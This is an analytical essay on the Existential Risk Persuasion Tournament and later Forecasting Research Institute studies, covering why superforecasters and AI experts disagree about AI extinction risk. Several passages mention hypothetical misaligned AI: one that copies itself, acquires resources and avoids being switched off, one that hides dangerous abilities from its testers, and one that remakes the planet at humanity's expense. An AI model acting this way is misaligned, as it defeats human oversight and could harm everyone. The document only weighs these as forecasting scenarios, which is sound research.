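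Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Optimists noted that alignment research was growing, that AI systems could help with it, and that some AIs could restrain others. One team added that forecasters tend to underrate defence when there are no past cases. Pessimists replied that safety research was falling behind. Their best evidence was a forecasting contest on Hypermind, in which forecasters predicted too little progress on most AI benchmarks but too much on the only one related to safety. The team that cited the contest acknowledged that a single benchmark is weak evidence. Pessimists also expected companies to put profit first, and feared that the public would dismiss the danger because it sounded strange.

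A sudden takeoff, in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time, would make all of this worse and bring dangerous AI sooner. The usual argument was that an AI able to do AI research could improve itself, and that the improved version could do so faster still. One forecaster guessed that this loop would start after computing power grew by another 5 to 15 orders of magnitude (100,000 to a quadrillion times), or after equally large gains from better algorithms. That range is too wide to narrow down the date much. Hadshar lists no arguments against a sudden takeoff, but the sceptics' point about pathogens would also apply here, since an AI that thinks quickly may still have to wait for experiments, factories and deliveries.

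The last dispute in this group was whether people would hand over control to AI. Sceptics expected people to see the risk and keep a human in charge of anything dangerous. One saw no reason to let AI control nuclear weapons, because missiles take so long to arrive that faster decisions bring no benefit. Another team replied that armed forces want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, and might give AI a role in the mistaken belief that it would make fewer errors. Outside the armed forces, people might gradually hand over power supplies or finance for the sake of efficiency. Optimists thought governments would regulate AI once it became a risk, and one suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could restrict their work. The pessimists on the same question "did not seem to think that regulation was possible".

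Karger thinks people disagreed much more about regulation and risk than about the pace of progress. If he is right, the tournament's dispute about AI was largely about governments, armies and companies.

### Arguments about extinction only

According to one team, the most common argument against AI extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Two million people live in the Sahara, and a single uncontacted tribe might survive even the worst engineered disease. Villagers in Papua New Guinea would be no threat to an AGI, so it would have no more reason to hunt them down than to exterminate raccoons. Another team asked why an AI that wanted resources would fight over the Earth when space has far more.

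These arguments work well against an AI that kills people one place at a time because they are in its way, but fail against one that changes the whole planet for some other purpose. One team imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding, and another, one that cools the climate because computers run better in the cold. An AI that turned all available matter into computing equipment would not need to look for survivors either. Rival AIs might also wipe out humanity as a by-product of fighting each other. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI could acquire that kind of power, and the teams had little evidence on this.

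The argument from remote populations also explains little of the gap between the groups. It should lower a forecaster's estimate for extinction but not for catastrophe, and most of the gap on extinction comes from the groups' different forecasts for catastrophe.

### Who took part

The two groups also differed in background. Many of the experts belonged to a social circle in which people already discussed AI risk.

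| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Had attended an effective altruism meetup | 42% | 9% |
| Spent over 200 hours in the past year on existential risk | 44% | 11% |
| Dropped out | 51% | 19% |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers. Its members could raise the experts' median simply by being numerous. Suppose that 42% of the AI experts had attended a meetup, as among experts generally, and that three-quarters of those gave extinction by 2100 more than 3%. Since 3% was the median, about half of all the AI experts were above it, so about 32% of those who had not attended a meetup must have been above it too. In a profession where only 5% go to such meetups, about 34% of people would then give more than 3%, and the profession's median would be lower. (The three-quarters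 and the 5% are invented, and the rest is a calculation from them.)

This doesn't show that the experts were wrong. Some may have gone to a meetup because their work had already made them worry about AI. A better test would compare the forecasts of AI experts who had attended a meetup with those of experts who had not, although with about 30 people, only a large difference would be informative.

But selection may also have narrowed the measured gap between experts and superforecasters. Karger points out that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong. If many others stayed away for that reason, the superforecasters' median is higher than it would have been if they had taken part.

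Karger is not very worried about the expert sample, because its estimates resemble those in earlier expert surveys. But those surveys have the same sampling problem, which makes the resemblance less reassuring. A commenter on Hadshar's post notes that only 17% of the AI researchers invited to a 2022 survey responded, and people who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer questions about it.

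The dropout rates may reflect personality as well as workload. Forecasting is a hobby for superforecasters, but spending months on a tournament is an odd thing for a busy researcher to do. The experts who joined and stayed may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone, although nobody measured this. Dropout also changed the balance of the debate, which began with groups of nearly equal size and ended with almost two superforecasters for every expert. The dropout rates imply that about 39 of the 80 experts and 72 of the 89 superforecasters remained.

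### Whether the earlier estimates anchored the experts

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. The list in the question materials had four estimates of 5%, one of 10%, one of "0 to 10%" and one of 0.05%. The same reader suggests that the experts were unconsciously afraid to move far from 5%, while the superforecasters were better at resisting anchoring and noticed that the estimates came mostly from effective altruists. The public's answers shifted enormously when FRI asked for odds instead of percentages, which shows that anchoring is at least possible on this subject.

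The tournament's results only weakly support the anchoring explanation. The experts' median for extinction was 3%, close to the numbers on the list, but their median for catastrophe was 12%, above all of them. Their individual answers for extinction by 2100 mostly ranged from 0.1% to near certainty rather than clustering around 5%. The superforecasters had the same materials and gave 0.38%, so anchoring can explain the gap only if experts are much more prone to it. The five experts with the best reciprocal scores gave 0.24%.

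The list may even have lowered some forecasts. One participant, who put the risk of AI extinction at 22%, believed that many others took the 10% from Ord and a similar figure from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as the highest respectable forecast and didn't dare exceed it. Another thought that about an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's method, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps towards disaster, and put in their own numbers. He suspected that the method leads to answers near 5%, because people give steps they can't picture clearly a probability near one half. Five steps at 55% each multiply to about 5%. Both participants were writing from memory, and the second said he would have to check his notes.

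Many experts probably knew these estimates before the tournament, perhaps from the people who made them, so an answer close to 5% could come from a shared opinion as easily as from the list. To separate the two, FRI would have had to show the list to only a random half of the participants.

### How little the forecasts moved

The organisers had expected argument to bring the groups together. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, reports that debate hardly brought participants any closer on the questions where they had differed most at the start, such as AI extinction by 2100. According to Astral Codex Ten, FRI went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and most kept their old numbers.

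The finding applies to the long-range questions. Karger says FRI had too few early forecasts on the short-range questions to compare them with the final ones, which he considers a flaw in the project. The groups did move closer on the cost of the largest AI training run in 2030. The experts' forecasts started far above the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, while the superforecasters' rose a little. A leak in 2023 put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million, above the superforecasters' median forecast of $35 million for 2024, so the experts probably moved in the wrong direction. If so, the tournament's clearest case of persuasion on AI made the experts less accurate, and convergence alone would not have shown that the debate was going well.

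The short-range questions also did little to help participants settle their disagreement about 2100, because both sides expected similar events by 2030. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the least worried third, and found hardly any short-range question on which their medians differed much.

A broader difference in outlook may have mattered more than any claim about AI, which would explain why people who feared AI also tended to fear nuclear war and disease. Karger suggests that some people see the world as fragile and others as resilient, or that they differ over how well regulators usually respond to danger. Someone who expects governments to fail will be pessimistic about AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and will remain so even after hearing a better argument about AI scaling.

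Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, by 2100 at about 0.004%. If the experts simply wrote larger numbers when they meant "unlikely", their figure should have been higher than the superforecasters'. The match favours Karger's explanation, but not decisively. Geologists and astronomers have published rates for natural disasters, and a habit of writing large numbers would show mainly on questions where forecasters have no such rates to look up.

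### Why months of debate changed so few minds

Fatigue is the simplest explanation. By the time superforecasters and experts met in mixed teams, they had been forecasting for months. One participant recalled that the organisers required forum activity in the first team stage but not afterwards, though he or she thought other causes of the stalemate mattered more. Another said he had lost motivation because the tournament demanded so much effort. McCluskey felt that discussion had largely stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. However, one participant remembered the later stages as the best.

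McCluskey also thought that 59 questions were far too many. In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says he would have preferred to focus on when AGI would become dangerous if nobody had aligned it, and on how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. Persuasion was slow even in his main success. He referred a forecaster who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the forecaster could then imagine that the problem might be solvable. But McCluskey suspected that this person had other, similar doubts and never described them.

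Participants had to do all this in written comments. Damien Laird, another participant, says he has often changed his mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread where people reply hours or days apart. He kept wanting to set up calls to examine people's assumptions, but accepted that calls would have been hard to organise and harder for researchers to analyse.

The order of the stages may have made participants more loyal to their own group. They worked with people like themselves before meeting the other group, and one participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both groups stubborn. The organisers had a good reason for this order, since it let them record each group's views before the other could influence them.

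The two sides also had little respect for each other's knowledge. One team wrote in its rationale that AI experts had a record of extreme optimism about progress and that readers should take their predictions "with a grain of salt". Many superforecasters suspected that recent advances were the latest round of hype, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He admits he was unprepared, having mostly forgotten that intelligent people still thought this way. The experts did not impress him either, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI's sample included some well-published AI researchers, but McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

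These recollections come from a handful of people who chose to write publicly, and McCluskey and the participant who gave 22% were both more worried about AI than most. Sceptical superforecasters who felt they had won the argument had less reason to write about it. The people who wrote these accounts also knew one another. McCluskey wrote on the funding site Manifund that Laird seemed more competent and diligent than most superforecasters in the tournament. Other participants remembered careless answers, such as a forecast that fewer than 100 more people would ever live.

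Fatigue, poor tools and low effort can't fully explain why the groups didn't converge. If they could, a better-run debate would have brought the groups together, but the 22 people in a 2023 exercise run by the Forecasting Research Institute hardly converged either, after spending 50 to 100 hours on AI alone.

In their journal article, Karger and colleagues argue that the result is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, rather than weighing the evidence as ideal reasoners do. They add that participants had less reason to be careful about forecasts for 2100 because nobody would be embarrassed by a bad one. As evidence, they point out that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts only for the long range and overestimated other people's worry.

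The evidence fits this account but also fits others. Someone who thinks that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable will give extreme forecasts for 2100 and ordinary ones for 2024 without being biased. Overestimating how many people share one's opinion is a common mistake and doesn't show that someone ignored contrary evidence. Both findings also concern only the worried participants, so they don't explain why the sceptics, who were the majority among the superforecasters, weren't persuaded.

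Ideal reasoners can also keep disagreeing when the evidence is weak. Suppose an expert puts the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and a superforecaster puts it at 0.38%, and both then learn something that is twice as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the expert moves to 5.8% and the superforecaster to 0.76%. The expert's figure is still almost 8 times the superforecaster's.

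But the other person's forecast is evidence too. If each had considered the other equally well informed, their forecasts should have converged. They did not, which suggests that low opinions of each other's competence mattered more than tiredness or the comment threads. This is an inference from a few people's recollections, and FRI did not measure it.

### Whether to defer to superforecasters or experts

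One reason to trust the superforecasters is that they were accurate on earlier questions about which they had no special knowledge. This was partly because they are good at combining other people's opinions, and in the XPT they could see the experts' arguments and the earlier estimates. Forecasting an AI catastrophe also requires knowledge of subjects other than AI. The reader who raised the anchoring problem argues that extinction by a hostile AI requires some kind of war between AI and humanity, and that people who build language models are not authorities on war, weapons or how states respond to threats. Many of the disputes in the rationales, over regulation, nuclear command and military rivalry, are close to the geopolitical questions on which superforecasters first showed their accuracy.

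Another reader answers that geopolitics is unusually easy for generalists to forecast. Most people absorb some of it from news and books, and a forecaster can usually find similar past events to start from. Forecasters had neither advantage with AI in 2022, since the systems in question did not exist and few outsiders followed the technical work. Alexander's comparison of the tournament's questions supports this. Both groups gave sensible and fairly similar answers on natural pandemics and climate change, where there are long records, but disagreed about engineered diseases, nuclear war and AI. Technical knowledge should count for more when there is no record of how often such events happen. Samotsvety, another group of forecasters who have done very well in competitions, also gives a higher risk from AI than the typical superforecaster.

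The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so accuracy on short-range questions does not settle their disagreement.

Neither group had expertise in the whole path to disaster. AI experts know most about whether scaling will continue and whether engineers can align what they build. They have no special knowledge of whether a government would give an AI control of its weapons, or whether a disease could reach every island. The groups roughly agreed about capabilities, where the experts' advantage was clearest, and disagreed about harm. But they also differed on alignment, which is a technical question, and that is the best reason to give the experts' higher figures some weight.

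Before the tournament, Alexander put the probability of human extinction from AI at 33%, far above either group's median. He thought he ought to respect such a well-designed exercise, but McCluskey's account of the arguments made in it left him less impressed, and he lowered his estimate only to between 20% and 25%.

Karger recommends trying both groups' forecasts in any decision that depends on them, rather than choosing one. He warns that the truth may not lie between the two medians, since both groups may be bad at judging very small probabilities. Matt Clancy, an economist who studied whether the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers, got very different results depending on which group's forecasts he used. Karger says people should be less sure of a conclusion when this happens.

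## Follow-up studies of the disagreement

In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration to test whether more time on AI and better conversations would bring the two sides closer, as some readers of the XPT results later suspected. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants disagreed almost as much after eight weeks as at the start.

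### How the collaboration worked

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain how FRI chose the participants. The sceptics had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT, and their reasoning had impressed the researchers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and FRI expected each of them to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then through a wider search.

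FRI picked people who disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far superforecasters and AI experts differ in general. The study can show how people with these views reason and whether arguments change their minds, but not how common the views are.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The rest of the debate took place on an online forum. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

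They forecast "existential catastrophe", which means either extinction or a collapse, starting before 2100, in which the world's population stays below 1 million or its yearly GDP below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The XPT's AI extinction requires the population to fall below 5,000. If AI left 500,000 survivors whose descendants never recovered, this would count only in the collaboration. If 4,000 people survived and their descendants repopulated the Earth, it would count only in the XPT. Neither includes AI takeovers that most people survive.

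| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4%–55% |

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end (calculated). Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six gave the political reaction to AI that spring as their reason. Only one cited evidence about a reference class, having learned that the arrival of modern humans was less deadly for other human species than the participant had assumed.

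Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One of the five who raised theirs had seen a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic realised this was inconsistent, because someone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now, and so multiplied the forecast by ten, and later by ten again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

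FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors did affect their forecasts. But the concerned participants' median was 32%, so the groups still differed by 31 percentage points on a question that doesn't depend on whether a few people survive in remote places.

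### Whether the groups understood each other

FRI first hypothesised that the two sides disagreed because they had not engaged enough or did not understand each other's arguments. To test this, FRI asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The two sides' lists matched well. Sceptics said that extinction requires many steps to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and the concerned participants attributed the same arguments to them. The sceptics were equally good at listing the other side's reasons, such as the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless.

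Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the hypothesis in one place and "strong evidence" in another. The weaker description fits better, because someone can list an argument correctly without appreciating its strength, and some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. FRI had also chosen sceptics whose forecasts had stayed below 1% throughout the XPT, so the result is weak evidence about people who are new to the arguments.

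### Whether events by 2030 would settle the dispute

The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, their forecasts would move closer together once they saw what happened. FRI and the participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast. They collected about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the best into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants gave the chance of a "yes" and their forecast of existential catastrophe if the answer was "yes". FRI calculated the forecast for "no" from these.

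One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The table shows the answers of a middling pair of participants, under names FRI invented for them.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
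|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To work out how much closer the answer should bring them, FRI first combined their probabilities of a "yes", 15% and 31.5%, by taking the geometric mean of the corresponding odds, 0.176 to 1 and 0.460 to 1. This gives odds of 0.285 to 1, or a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 22.2% of 30.3 plus 77.8% of 19.2, or 21.7 points (calculated), about one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and get a reduction of 5.35%.

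A "yes" would push Blake and Yael further apart. They would converge only if the answer were "no", because Yael would then be less worried after years of progress without these abilities. The medians follow the same pattern. The concerned participants put the chance of a "yes" at 25% and would lower their forecast from 25% to 22.8% after a "no". The sceptics put the chance of a "yes" at 1%, and it would raise their median forecast from 0.1% to 1%.

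Some participants would change their forecasts much more than the medians suggest. A sceptic called Kim would move from 0.02% to 5% after a "yes", reasoning that an AI that copies itself in secret would be a danger for decades. A concerned participant called Ume would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a hostile system clever enough to have these abilities would hide them from its testers, so a system that showed them would probably be on our side.

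#### Value of information

The METR question can also be scored for one person at a time. The value of information (VOI) of a question is how much somebody expects to learn from its answer about the outcome they care about, here existential catastrophe. Let *p* be a person's current forecast, *c* the chance of a "yes", and *a* and *b* the forecasts after "yes" and "no". Then

VOI = *c* × *D*(*a*, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*b*, *p*)

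*D*(*x*, *p*) = *x* log(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) log[(1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*)]

where *D* measures the size of a change from *p* to *x*, and the logarithms are to base 10. For Yael, *D* is 0.0066 after a "yes" and 0.0016 after a "no", so the VOI is 31.5% of the first plus 68.5% of the second, or 0.0032.

To put that number in context, FRI divides it by the VOI of a perfect question, one that would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. For Yael, a perfect question has a VOI of 0.234, so the METR question has 1.35% of the maximum. For Blake, the figure is about 0.01% (calculated), because neither answer would change his forecast much.

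A shocking event scores low if the person considers it very unlikely. This limits how much any question can be expected to change a sceptic's forecast. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that the answer will raise it above 1%, because that alone would put the current forecast above 0.1%.

The most informative questions mostly differed between the groups. Among those that resolve by 2030, the concerned participants would learn most from whether at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk (2.43% of the maximum for the median participant). The sceptics would learn most from whether the median XPT superforecaster's estimate had risen to 5% or more (1.15% of the maximum). Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether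 the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that events by 2030 explain little of the disagreement about 2100. The groups did expect different things in the near term. For example, the concerned participants gave compulsory testing an 80% chance and the sceptics gave it 10%, but learning whether it was introduced would not change the median forecast in either group. A combination of surprises might change forecasts more than any single one, but FRI didn't ask about combinations.

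The concerned participants placed the most value on the question of whether economic growth will meet the postmortem survey's definition of TAI by 2070. Their median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Vincent, who was concerned, would put the probability of catastrophe at 60% if the growth happened, because an AI useful enough to transform the economy would also be powerful enough to do terrible harm. Stella, also concerned, would drop to 1%. The question excludes production by AI outside human control, so she took a "yes" as proof that people had learned to control very capable systems. Her argument may help explain why the AI experts in the postmortem survey thought TAI less dangerous than AGI.

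These conditional forecasts are not very reliable. Concerned participants' median forecast of existential catastrophe was 37% when they spent ten minutes on how they would react to two AI disasters of increasing size by 2030, but 17% when they spent an hour on nearly the same question. They also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet political attention was the main reason they gave for lowering them during the project. Much of the ranking of questions is also noise, because each group had only 11 people. When FRI drew repeated random samples from each group, only the top few places stayed fairly stable.

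### Harm after 2100 and harm short of extinction

FRI's third hypothesis was that the groups had different expectations about the more distant future. At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years. They were human extinction caused by AI, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10. (The median country scored 5.7 in 2020–2022.)

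| When AI causes at least one of these harms | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned, per year (calculated) | Sceptics, per year (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 0.56% | 0.10% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% | 0.002% | 0.03% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% | | |

Over the whole period, the groups are close. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance that at least one of these harms would happen, and the sceptics gave 30%. (The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to 40%, because medians need not sum.)

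The concerned participants and the sceptics therefore disagreed mainly about how soon this broad set of harms would come. The concerned participants expected most of the danger before 2100 and very little afterwards. The sceptics expected the yearly risk to be highest in the twenty-second century, and they were the more pessimistic group about the period from 2100 on. In the postmortem survey, the superforecasters likewise gave a yearly risk of extinction that kept growing after 2100.

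The two groups gave almost the same chance, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Sceptics explained their later dates by saying that the last few per cent of tasks might be the hardest, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might decide not to use powerful AI widely even if they could build it. Sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would make that decision by 2100, compared with the concerned participants' 4%.

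For this century, the groups also disagree about how severe the harm would be.

| By 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI deliberately causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly through human misuse of AI | 2% | 4% |
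| Well-being below 4, without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |
| AI in wide use, well-being between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| AI in wide use, well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |

The probabilities of the three kinds of extinction add up to 15.5% for the concerned participants and less than 0.1% for the sceptics. Those of the three harms short of extinction add up to 8% and 7.5% respectively (both sums are calculated). Almost all of the gap before 2100 is therefore about extinction. The concerned participants were also far more hopeful about the best outcome. They expected AI to turn out either very well or fatally, while the sceptics put more weight on outcomes in between.

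Rosenberg and colleagues are right that the groups agree more over longer periods and about a broader set of harms, but it is unclear whether the sceptics expect extinction in later centuries or not at all. For the thousand-year period, FRI asked only about the whole set of harms, not extinction alone, so the sceptics' 30% could consist mostly of misery and population loss, as their 7.6% for this century does.

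A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study shared most of the concerned group's views but found its focus on extinction misleading. The reader considered extinction about one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. The reader also asked whether AI would have "displaced" humans if people merely followed the advice of AI systems that served them well. If participants answered that question differently, the wording accounts for some of the 405 years between the two median dates.

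### Different starting points

The fourth hypothesis was that the groups differed in their general worldview. One such difference, described by a participant called Teshi, is that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants list the things that must go right for it to survive. As an invented example, suppose there are five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of going wrong. The chance of extinction is 3% if extinction requires all five to go wrong, but 97% if survival requires all five to go right. Two people could therefore agree on how uncertain every step is and still reach opposite conclusions.

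The groups also compared AI with different past events. The sceptics argued that the world usually changes slowly and that people have often predicted upheavals that never came. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans on most continents wiped out many of the large mammals there. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

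The best evidence for this hypothesis is how little the groups trusted each other's judgment. If the alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change. One sceptic explained that these researchers had already failed to convince him, so he saw no reason to follow them if they changed their minds. This fits with some XPT participants' descriptions of suspicion between the groups.

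FRI tested the fourth hypothesis, that the disagreement reflects a general difference in outlook, less directly than the others. The evidence for it comes mostly from what participants wrote about AI, but a general difference should also appear on other subjects. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking this by running the same kind of project on a different dispute.

### The conditional trees study

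McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find questions about the near future that would be more informative about extinction than most. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a forecast of human extinction caused by AI by 2100, using the XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors, and then named events that would change it a lot. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in a chain had already happened. These chains are the "trees" of the title.

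The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Seven superforecasters and one forecaster with a similar record but no official title then estimated how likely a "yes" was on each question and how a "yes" or a "no" would change their forecasts. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the value of information, as in the adversarial collaboration.

The researchers compared 13 of the 75 questions from the interviews with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher for informativeness than all 10 popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two kinds of question were equally informative. Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, those from the interviews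 were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

| Question | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|
| *From the interviews* | |
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or free movement (2030) | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning (2030) | 1.68% |
| *From forecasting websites* | |
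| Success in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
| A computer passes a demanding Turing test | 0.27% |

"Nine times as informative" is a ratio of two small numbers. These raters judged even the best 2030 question to be less than 4% as informative as a perfect one, so they expected to learn little about extinction by 2030. The popular questions were also an easy standard to beat, because forecasting websites don't choose questions for how informative they are about extinction, and people often answer them out of interest in the event itself.

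The result also depends on who rated the questions. All eight raters came from the more sceptical side, and McCaslin and colleagues found some signs that the experts, whose average forecast of AI extinction was 17%, valued different questions. Both groups found questions about concrete harm informative, but the experts put more weight on questions about alignment. The adversarial collaboration had found a similar split, which makes this one more believable, although neither sample was large or random. The eight raters' judgments suggest that questions drawn from interviews are better than popular ones, but eight people are too few to show which question governments should watch.

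The method is labor-intensive, requiring more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully worded questions, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews and some use of language models. They also propose returning to the forecasters as the questions resolve in 2030, to check whether they change their minds as much as they said they would.

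## Forecasts checked against what has happened since 2022

In September 2025, FRI published a study of forecast accuracy on the 38 XPT questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of that year. (The XPT had 59 questions, so the 172 presumably count each deadline separately.) The resolved questions covered AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The experts had given higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the AI progress that occurred, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

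### Accuracy on the resolved questions

FRI expressed accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores vary. The most and least accurate groups of XPT participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a forecaster 0.18 standard deviations above the median does better than 57% of participants (calculated). Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

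Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions. Many were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster could do well just by expecting little to change, so the overall scores are a poor measure of who can foresee a break with the past. The participants' median forecasts did better than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that they beat the no-change formula, but not that they beat the trend formula.

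The experts' errors on climate technology may help to explain why their lead on AI did not make them more accurate overall.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups expected too much progress on hydrogen, and the experts expected more. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. The AI experts and climate experts were different people, so the AI experts may still have had insight into their field. But if experts in general tend to expect fast progress, the AI experts' better forecasts are weaker evidence of that insight.

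FRI also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. By contrast, people with high reciprocal scores had given lower estimates of catastrophe.

This test could have missed a real link between forecasting skill and risk estimates. With 169 participants, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction (calculated), and with only 38 questions, luck can affect scores a lot. If the true correlation were 0.3 and skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in scores, the measured correlation would be about 0.15, too small to distinguish from chance.

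### Four AI results and a likelihood ratio

Both groups underestimated AI progress. FRI reports the probabilities they gave to four results that AI systems have since achieved. Three are scores on language-model tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth, achieved in July 2025, is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

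| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The last column gives likelihood ratios, which show how strongly each observation favours one view over the other by comparing how probable it was under each. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 in the experts' favour. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about the pace of AI would then give the experts' view a probability of 98.5%.

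But the results were surely not independent, because faster progress in language models than people expected could alone have produced all four. In the extreme case, AI achieves the three test scores whenever it wins the gold by mid-2025. The chance of all four results is then the chance of the gold, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The ratio falls to 3.7, and the probability that the experts' view is right falls from 98.5% to 79%. If the four results carry as much information as two independent ones, the ratio is about 8 and the probability 89% (all calculated).

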